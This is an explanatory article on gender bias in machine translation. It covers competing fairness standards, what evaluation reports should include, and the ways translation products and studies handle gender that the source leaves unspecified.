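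The share of "she" across all jobs can also hide a difference that is obvious within a single job. In 95 of every 100 tests with 300 sentences, the coin toss would write "she" between about 44 and 56 percent of the time, and the proportional system between about 51 and 59 percent. These ranges overlap, so the overall share from one test may not distinguish the systems. The 100 sentences about nurses would distinguish them, because the coin toss writes "she" for about 50 and the proportional system for about 90. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021), a paper on how models exaggerate biases in their training data, recommends confidence intervals because a model's fairness also varies from one run to another.

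### Which standards a system can meet together

Some standards conflict only for certain jobs or certain mixes of sentences. The table covers systems that choose "he" or "she" from the job alone.

| Standards | When a system can meet both |
|---|---|
| Fewest wrong guesses, and workforce shares in each job | Every job is evenly split or has workers of only one gender |
| Fewest wrong guesses, and parity in each job | Every job is evenly split |
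| Workforce shares in each job, and parity in each job | Every job is evenly split |
| Fewest wrong guesses, and parity overall | Half the sentences are about jobs done mostly by women |
| Workforce shares in each job, and parity overall | The share of women, averaged over the sentences, is 50% |
| Fewest wrong guesses, and common beliefs | People associate each job with the gender that does most of it |

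Overall parity is the easiest of these standards to satisfy by accident. If the invented test had 143 sentences about engineers instead of 100, the proportional system would write "she" half the time, and the majority system would do so with 200. An evaluator can therefore make either system pass or fail by changing the mix of jobs, so overall parity means little unless there is a separate reason for choosing that mix.

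Common beliefs and workforce majorities often point to the same gender. If people in the invented country thought of accountants as men, a system that followed their beliefs would write "he" for accountants, and it would guess wrong 28.3 percent of the time instead of 21.7. For nurses and engineers, it would choose the same gender as the majority system. This overlap makes it hard to tell from outputs which of the two a system reflects. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues found only slightly higher correlations with stereotype ratings published in 1975 than with recent labour statistics (0.69 and 0.63 for Claude 3.5 in French).

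Neutrality can be combined with any of these standards if the other standard applies only to outputs that still have a gender. A system could write "they" for 80 of the 100 nurses and divide the other 20 between "he" and "she" in proportion to the workforce. Its outputs would be mostly neutral, and the gendered ones would match the census. If every output is neutral, the second standard has no outputs to apply to, so the system cannot be said to meet it. Neutrality does conflict with a convention that calls for the masculine generic, because a sentence cannot both use a masculine form and avoid one.

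None of these standards conflicts with accuracy about people whose gender the source gives, since they apply to different people.

### What an evaluation report should state

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that more than half did not specify whether their standard for outputs was the world as it is or as it should be. A request to translate a sentence about a nurse doesn't specify a standard either.

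Some models distinguish between predicting an outcome and deciding what is fair when a prompt makes the difference explicit. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, gave six language models 697 scenarios about two equally qualified people and asked what was likely to happen to them and what should happen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 treated the two people equally much more often when deciding than when predicting, while GPT-5.5 did not. A translation prompt normally includes no request for either a prediction about the workforce or a fair decision, so an evaluator can't assume the model was attempting the one being scored.

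A report on gender in translation should give the following:

1. The conditions of the test. These include the languages, date, system version, prompt, amount of text supplied, and whether the system searched or sampled. Murillo and colleagues warn that small changes to a prompt can noticeably change a language model's translations. They also removed most of the randomness from several models to make the results repeatable, which hides variation that ordinary users would see.
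2. How the evaluator decided that a person's gender was unspecified, with a separate score for people whose gender the source gives.
3. The standard, the reason for choosing it, and which direction counts as better. Bhargava and colleagues note that whether a lean towards disadvantaged candidates is desirable depends on the reader's values. Similarly, writing "she" for 40 percent of the engineers in the invented example is an error by the workforce standard and an improvement by that of parity.
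4. The reference distribution, if there is one, with its country, year and job categories, and why it suits these texts.
5. The number of masculine, feminine, neutral and unidentified outputs for each job. Otherwise readers can't tell how many outputs a measure such as the prior bias of Manna and colleagues leaves out. With 60 masculine, 10 feminine, 20 neutral and 10 unidentified outputs, the feminine share is 10 percent of all outputs but 14 percent of the gendered ones.
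6. The formula, and whether the evaluator applied it to each job or to all sentences together. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) points out that each measure of gender bias reflects a different definition, and that evaluators can use one measure with many datasets. Czarnowska (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, traces the disagreements between existing measures to choices of this kind. Wang and colleagues advise against averaging tests that rest on different values, so a workforce score and a neutrality score should stay separate.
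7. The range of results that chance could produce, from repeated runs where possible.
8. Who or what judged the outputs, and how often the judgements were right. If a language model compares a masculine translation with a feminine one, each should come first half the time. All six models tested by Bhargava and colleagues favoured whichever of two identical candidates came first when they had to choose.

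The counts for each job matter most, because a reader can use them to recalculate the result by another standard. A clear verdict on the majority system would read: "We judged this system by how few wrong guesses it makes about workers in this country. It wrote 'she' for all 100 nurses and all 100 accountants and 'he' for all 100 engineers, which gives the fewest wrong guesses possible without neutral wording. It fails the standard of neutrality because it gave a gender in all 300 sentences although the source gave none. It also fails the standard of parity within jobs because it used only one gender for each job."

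## Choosing an output when the target language requires a gender

A system has to produce a translation whichever standard an evaluator prefers. Microsoft's *Bing Search*, a page of design guidance, uses the example "Let's get our lawyer's opinion on this issue." Spanish has *abogado* for a male lawyer and *abogada* for a female one, and the word for "our" must match the noun's gender. A system can handle this in five ways.

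| Option | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| One gendered form | *la opinión de nuestro abogado* |
| Both forms side by side | One translation with *nuestra abogada*, another with *nuestro abogado* |
| Neutral rewording | *la opinión de nuestra asesoría jurídica* ("our legal department's opinion") |
| New ending | *la opinión de nuestre abogade* |
| Question to the user | "Is the lawyer a woman or a man, or would you rather not say?" |

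### One gendered form

A system can output *nuestro abogado* without asking the user anything, and the phrase works equally well in a book, a subtitle or a spoken translation. It follows the convention of the masculine generic and matches the workforce majority wherever most lawyers are men. It never meets the standard of neutrality, and if the lawyer is a woman, somebody has to notice the mistake and correct it.

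When a system gives only one form, it is usually masculine. *Identifying Gender Stereotypes and Biases in Automated Translation from English to Italian* (2025) reports that Google Translate gave a masculine Italian form for 91 of 157 gender-neutral English words and a feminine form for 32.

Even this simple option can fail in a long text if the system doesn't keep to its choice. Lardelli (2026), in *From Binary Defaults to Contextual Bias*, studied Italian translations of passages from a German novel about Delia, who is neither a man nor a woman. Conventional translation systems often switched between masculine and feminine forms for Delia from one sentence to the next. Both forms are wrong for Delia, but switching would be a fault in any text because readers may think a second person has appeared.

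### Both forms side by side

On 6 December 2018, Google Translate began to offer both a feminine and a masculine translation when a user typed a single word such as "surgeon" for translation into French, Italian, Portuguese or Spanish. From Turkish into English, the feature also covered phrases and sentences. Kuczmarski, the product manager, explained that a single answer had "inadvertently replicated gender biases that already existed", and presented the change as part of a company-wide effort to promote fairness. This reason was normative, and he didn't argue that the old pronouns failed to match the share of women among doctors. At first the feature worked only on the website, and Google left non-binary forms for later.

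In the Turkish version Johnson described, a program first had to recognise sentences that leave gender open. This is harder than looking for the pronoun *o*, because a sentence like *Biliyor mu?* ("Does she know?" or "Does he know?") contains no pronoun at all. Google therefore trained a classifier on thousands of examples that people had labelled. If it classified a sentence as gender-neutral, the system requested a feminine, a masculine and an ordinary translation. A final check compared the feminine and masculine versions. If they differed in anything except gender, such as "really" in one and "actually" in the other, the user saw only the ordinary translation.

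This caution limited how often the feature appeared. Google estimated that about 10 percent of Turkish queries were ambiguous and that the system showed both versions for only about 60 percent of those, or roughly 6 percent of all Turkish queries.

In April 2020, Google replaced the method for Turkish and added Hungarian, Finnish and Persian. The new system translates the sentence once. If the English contains a gender that the source lacks, a second program rewrites it with the other gender, so the rest of the wording stays the same. To train that program, engineers took ordinary English sentences and swapped the pronouns. "Her" can become either "him" or "his", so a language model chose the version that made a likely sentence. Johnson (2020), in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, measured the improvement as follows:

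bias reduction = (old rate of bias − new rate of bias) / old rate of bias

Google defined bias as making a gender choice that the source doesn't specify. This is close to the standard of neutrality, and Google counted a pair of versions as meeting it. It measured the relative reduction in bias, so a system that used to show bias in 90 percent of cases and now does so in 45 percent has a reduction of 50 percent. The reduction for Turkish rose from 60 to 95 percent, and the three added languages reached at least 90 percent.

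Offering a feminine and a masculine translation together avoids choosing for the user and represents the two genders equally. But neither version leaves gender open, and neither suits a lawyer who is not a man or a woman. The final reader will see only one version, and a user who doesn't know Spanish may copy whichever comes first. According to Google's current help page, the order is alphabetical by label, which puts "feminine" before "masculine" in English.

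Offering a pair of translations also works badly for longer texts. A sentence about a lawyer and an accountant has four possible gender combinations, and a document about ten people has 1,024. Apple's *Improving How Machine Translations Handle Grammatical Gender Ambiguity* notes that earlier research offered only an all-masculine and an all-feminine version, neither of which is right if the lawyer is a woman and the accountant a man. Apple's Translate app lets the user choose each person's gender separately when translating from English into Spanish, French or Portuguese.

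A spoken translation would have to say the whole sentence twice to give both gendered forms, so speech systems normally choose one. Slator's *How Microsoft Wants to Address Gender Bias in AI Speech Translation* reports that Microsoft's researchers found a persistent masculine bias in these systems, even when the speaker's voice gave evidence of their gender.

A writer can also put both forms into one sentence, as in *nuestra abogada o nuestro abogado*. This suits a notice addressed to people the writer has never met. In a message about one particular lawyer, it suggests that the writer doesn't know who the lawyer is.

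### Neutral rewording

*Nuestra asesoría jurídica* leaves the lawyer's gender open but implies that the company has a legal department. *Una opinión jurídica* ("a legal opinion") avoids that implication but omits that the opinion should come from "our lawyer". Which change matters less depends on the text, so a fixed list of neutral replacements is not enough.

In *What about em?*, Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023) asked German speakers to translate "Liam received a good grade, so they were happy." One repeated the name (*also war Liam glücklich*). Another left out the pronoun by joining the two halves of the sentence (*und war deshalb froh*), which reads as ordinary German. A third wrote *die Person*, which is neutral but sounds oddly distant for someone just mentioned by name.

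Italian speakers usually omit subject pronouns, but doing so does not always leave gender open. In the translations Lardelli examined, the systems often omitted the pronoun but marked gender in a following word. For example, they translated a sentence about Delia's lifelong fear of heights with *fin da quando era bambina* ("since she was a girl"). *Fin dall'infanzia* ("since childhood") would have kept gender out of the sentence, but it requires rewording the whole phrase, not just dropping the pronoun.

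A good neutral rewording meets the standard of neutrality, but in the tests described earlier, systems often failed to produce one even when they detected the need. Rewording also gets harder as the text gets longer. One sentence about "our legal department" reads naturally, but a witness statement that mentions the lawyer forty times needs a solution for every article, adjective and participle that would reveal the lawyer's gender. In subtitles, a longer phrase also gives viewers more to read in limited time.

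### New pronouns and endings

Some speakers have created forms for people of any gender or for people who are neither men nor women. English has "xe" and "ey", some German speakers use *dey*, and some Italians replace gendered endings with the letter ə (schwa). The Spanish *nuestre abogade* ("our lawyer") can leave an unknown lawyer's gender open, which satisfies neutrality for readers who understand it that way. It can also describe someone who uses that form. In that case, the source specifies something about the person, and a faithful translation should try to keep it.

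Lauscher and colleagues tested the second job with Google Translate, Bing and DeepL. They put eight sets of English pronouns into 164 short sentences and translated the sentences into Danish, Farsi, French, German and Italian. (DeepL did not offer Farsi.) The pronouns included "he", "she", "they", "xe" and "ey", and rarer ones based on nouns, emoji and numbers. Native speakers judged the translations.

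Among the neutral and new pronouns, "they" stayed neutral most often. When the systems translated it with an existing singular form, 65 percent of those forms were neutral. But when sentences with "they" were translated into Italian, only half of the results were grammatical. The systems copied "xe" and "ey" unchanged about 58 percent of the time. When they translated these pronouns instead, 56 percent became gendered pronouns. In German, "Olivia found eir ring" became *Olivia fand einen Eir-Ring*, which means "Olivia found an Eir ring."

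Grammar doesn't explain all of these failures. Danish has a recent neutral pronoun, *hen*, which can be translated into English as "they." Lauscher and colleagues found that none of the three systems used "they" for *hen*, and that roughly 72 percent of the translations used "he."

Later tests show some progress. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), which tested language models in English, not in translation, found that larger and better-trained models handled gender-diverse pronouns better. Nearly all models still tended to replace new pronouns with "he" or "she". In Lardelli's study, twelve translation students used systems of their own choice between November 2025 and March 2026. Ten of the conventional translations came from DeepL, one from Google Translate and one from Reverso. Lardelli checked 192 places where the Italian required a decision about gender. The systems gave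 the non-binary character a masculine or feminine form in 41 percent of them, dropped the subject pronoun in 34 percent and copied the German word in 9 percent. Because DeepL produced most of the translations, these percentages mostly describe how it handled a single page.

The students also used ChatGPT-4o, Gemini and Claude, writing their own prompts. Unlike the conventional systems, these chatbots tried to write inclusively, with neutral rewordings or the schwa. They also used too many feminine forms, apparently because of clues in the story, and produced words that don't fit Italian grammar.

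Italian makes this task unusually hard. *Ragazzo* ("boy") and *ragazza* ("girl") differ only in the last vowel, so *ragazzə* is easy to form. But *scrittore* and *scrittrice* (a male and a female writer) differ by more than a vowel, so a translator has to choose between *scrittorə*, built on the masculine form, and *scrittricə*, built on the feminine. Pronouns are harder still, because "him" and "her" are *lo* and *la*, while "to him" and "to her" are *gli* and *le*. If a writer uses *lə* for all four, readers can't tell from the pronoun whether it means "them", as in "I saw them", or "to them", as in "I gave them something".

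An Italian ending written with an asterisk is also difficult to use in speech because it has no obvious pronunciation. Practice can help with some of this. In a keynote at the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies (GITT 2026)*, Sofie Decock reported that interpreters became more fluent and accurate after training in non-binary language.

### Asking the user

Once someone who knows the lawyer specifies the lawyer's gender, all the standards require the same form for that sentence.

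Fairslator is a tool that works on top of other translation systems. Given a sentence like "I am a doctor", it detects that the target language has two words for "doctor", asks which the user means and changes the translation to match. It also asks about polite and familiar forms of "you", which English doesn't distinguish. It covers English into German, French, Czech and Irish, and Měchura is rebuilding it as open-source software at the University of Vienna (Měchura, 2026, *The past and future of Fairslator*).

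DeepL announced a similar feature, Clarify, in March 2025 (The Star, *DeepL announces interactive translation feature to 'clarify' context*, 2025). Its questions cover idioms, dates and words with several meanings, as well as gender. DeepL's *Context matters! Introducing Clarify, your on-demand translation expert* also uses the example of a lawyer, and notes that German has masculine, feminine and gender-neutral terms for the profession.

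Asking users questions takes time and attention. DeepL's *How we made Clarify* says that early prototypes took 20 seconds to produce questions, compared with about two seconds in the finished product. The developers also group related questions to limit how often the system asks about the same lawyer in a long document.

A more basic limit of asking the user is that they may not know the answer. A company writing to its own lawyer knows the lawyer's gender, but someone translating a letter from a stranger knows only what the letter reveals. A tool that offers only "man" or "woman" would make that user guess. It also needs an "unknown" option, with an acceptable neutral wording. Asking is also difficult when a system translates a live speech or thousands of web pages overnight.

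### What the products offer

The companies' own pages describe the following features for gender.

| Product | What it offers | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | A feminine and a masculine version | Single words in several languages; short phrases and sentences in fewer |
| Microsoft Bing | A feminine and a masculine version | English into Spanish, French and Italian |
| Apple Translate | A choice for each person | English into Spanish, French and Portuguese |
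| DeepL Clarify | Questions about gender and other ambiguities | Between English and German |

Microsoft introduced its feature in 2023 in the post *Bing's gendered translations tackle bias in translation*. DeepL includes Clarify in its paid Pro subscription and still describes it on the *Clarify* page as a feature for English and German. Google's feature reached the iPhone app about three years after the website, according to Pocketnow's *Google Translate can now suggest gender-specific translations*. The help page says it still doesn't work with every Google Translate option.

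Google's newest addition, which Sheets (2026) announced in *Get more context and understand translations more deeply*, uses Gemini to suggest alternative wordings in the Translate app and has a button for follow-up questions. The feature started in the United States and India, and Google promotes it as help with tone and idioms. A user could ask it about the lawyer's gender, but only after noticing that the translation specified one.

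Chatbots have the same weakness. A user can ask for a neutral version or for all the possible versions, and the chatbot can reply with a question, but the results depend on the prompt. Lardelli's students were working on a novel with a non-binary character and could give further instructions after each answer, so their experience doesn't show what a chatbot writes when someone pastes in a sentence and asks for a Spanish translation.

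An evaluator has to test the product the way its users access it. Lauscher and colleagues used Google Translate through a spreadsheet and noticed that its ordinary interface gave different translations. A company that translates its documents through a spreadsheet or another program may never see the feminine and masculine versions shown on the website.

### What it costs to correct a translation

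*What the Harm?* (2024) measured the work that a masculine default creates for people who need feminine forms. Eighty-eight people, mostly professional translators but including 14 secondary-school students, corrected Google Translate's Italian, Spanish or German translations of English sentences. Each set had 250 sentences. For each translation, one person corrected it to describe a woman and another corrected it to describe a man, so differences in sentence difficulty cannot explain the results. Everyone did both kinds of correction, in a balanced order, and nobody saw the same sentence twice.

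Two sets came from Wikipedia biographies, one with words like "she" that indicate gender and one without. A third came from talks in which the speaker says "I".

| Sentences and editors | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Sentences changed, feminine | Sentences changed, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies with a gender clue, Italian | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 142 | 83 |
| Talks, Italian | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min | 226 | 58 |
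| Biographies without a clue, Italian | 2 h 38 min | 57 min | 243 | 70 |
| Biographies without a clue, Spanish | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 242 | 93 |
| Biographies without a clue, German | 2 h 12 min | 30 min | 228 | 40 |
| Biographies without a clue, Italian, students | 2 h 8 min | 29 min | 242 | 38 |

On average, the feminine versions took slightly more than twice as long to edit and needed about 13 edits per hundred words, compared with 4 for the masculine ones. The time ratio would probably be smaller in a real working day, because unedited sentences, most of them masculine, counted as zero seconds even though the editor still had to read them.

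The sentence in the first row, "She was appointed Archdeacon", gives the person's gender, so a masculine translation is an error by any standard. The sentences in the remaining rows leave gender open, and the gap was much wider for them.

*What the Harm?* also estimated who pays for the extra editing that the feminine version needs. It assumed a translation price of 9 euro cents per word and applied two common ways of charging for corrections to 5,629 words, the average length of the three Italian sets that professionals corrected. When the price depends on the amount of editing, the feminine version costs €202.63 and the masculine €177.30. Under the other method, both cost €177.30 and the translator does the extra editing unpaid.

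The measured editing work is better evidence than the €25 price difference, which depends on where the price list sets its thresholds. Customers pay 35 percent of the normal rate for texts that need fewer than 10 edits per hundred words and 40 percent for those that need between 10 and 20. The feminine texts averaged 10.92. With slightly fewer edits, the two versions would have cost the same, and the translator would have carried the whole burden under either method.

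*What the Harm?* found only a weak correlation between this effort and the gap between feminine and masculine translations on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. An evaluator who wants to know how much trouble a system causes its users should therefore measure that trouble directly.

The experiment used one translation system, and every sentence contained at least one word that had to change with gender, so the gap would be smaller in an ordinary letter. It also covered only masculine and feminine forms. For inclusive forms, Lardelli reports from an earlier 2025 study that correcting a machine translation is usually faster than translating from scratch, but translators still find the work mentally demanding because they have to keep deciding how to restructure sentences.

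### What readers accept and understand

Readers can react differently to the same form depending on whether it refers to people in general or to one person. *Dutch audience perceptions of human and machine-translated pronouns for non-binary referent in subtitles* (Daems, Van Hee and Van Muylem, 2026) examines the series *Sex Education*, in which the character Cal uses "they". Dutch has no settled equivalent. Where "they" was the subject, Netflix's human translators used the existing words *die* or *hen* in a new way. The machine translation system ModernMT used the plural *ze* in all 19 of these cases, as though Cal were several people.

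When 77 people rated the pronouns in general, *die* and *hen* both scored significantly higher than the plural. But earlier Dutch research cited by Daems and colleagues found the plural acceptable in statements about people in general. A system can therefore choose a wording that suits "any employee" but is wrong for a specific person such as Cal.

The participants also watched a 90-second clip with one of the three kinds of subtitle. Those who saw *die* gave the highest average scores, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The comparison excluded anyone who couldn't recall the Dutch pronoun afterwards. Of those who saw *hen*, 23 of 24 remembered it, compared with 13 of 19 for *die*. Forgetting a pronoun might mean that it read smoothly, so the exclusion may have removed some of the most satisfied viewers of *die*.

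In two studies, the main problem with new gender-inclusive forms seems to have been that they irritated readers, not that they confused them. In a 2024 experiment by Decock and others that Daems and colleagues describe, neither *die* nor *hen* made newspaper articles harder to understand. Readers found *hen* awkward as a subject and liked the text less, unless the article explained that the person was non-binary and used that pronoun. Lardelli mentions a 2026 study by Daems in which new inclusive endings in a translation didn't slow readers down or reduce their understanding.

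Irritation depends heavily on the reader. In the subtitle study, participants' attitudes to gender-fair language predicted their ratings better than age or gender did. The researchers recruited through their own networks, and 27 of the 77 participants identified as queer, so the average ratings do not represent the Dutch-speaking public.

People directly affected by these choices don't agree either. Lauscher and colleagues asked 44 people, recruited largely through queer organisations, how a system should translate their own or their friends' pronouns. The most popular answer was to use a pronoun with a matching identity in the target language, but many wanted the system to avoid pronouns or copy the original. Some used a neutral pronoun in English and a gendered one in their native language. Lauscher and colleagues recommend letting users set their own preferences and, where that isn't possible,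 avoiding gendered guesses.

### How far this evidence can decide between standards

Studies of users can replace some of the guesswork about how bad a wrong gender or an awkward sentence is. *What the Harm?* shows that correcting a wrong gender takes real working time. The Dutch experiments suggest that unfamiliar forms hurt comprehension less than critics might expect. Together, these findings strengthen the case for using neutral wording or asking the user which gender is meant, wherever a product can do so.

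They don't show which gender a system should choose when it can offer neither. If most of the people translating their own biographies are men, a masculine default leads to fewer corrections than a coin toss but leaves all of them to women. People can disagree about which is better and still accept every measurement in *What the Harm?*

The experiment's editors also knew whether each text was about a woman or a man, which is unknown in the disputed cases. A defender of the masculine generic can agree that a biography of a particular woman should use feminine forms and still use the masculine for "any applicant". The results count against a system that gives a user no easy way to supply her gender, but they are less relevant to a sentence whose subject nobody can identify.

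Reader preferences are limited as evidence in a similar way. If most Spanish readers prefer *nuestro abogado*, that is good evidence that it sounds natural, which matters to anyone who judges translations by usage. But it isn't evidence that the English author meant a man.

Some mistakes cause no measurable harm. The lawyer in Microsoft's sentence may never see the Spanish translation, and a reader who believes she is a man may act no differently. Someone who counts only harm then has little to object to, but someone who objects to added facts or demeaning messages has as much reason to object as when the mistake does harm.
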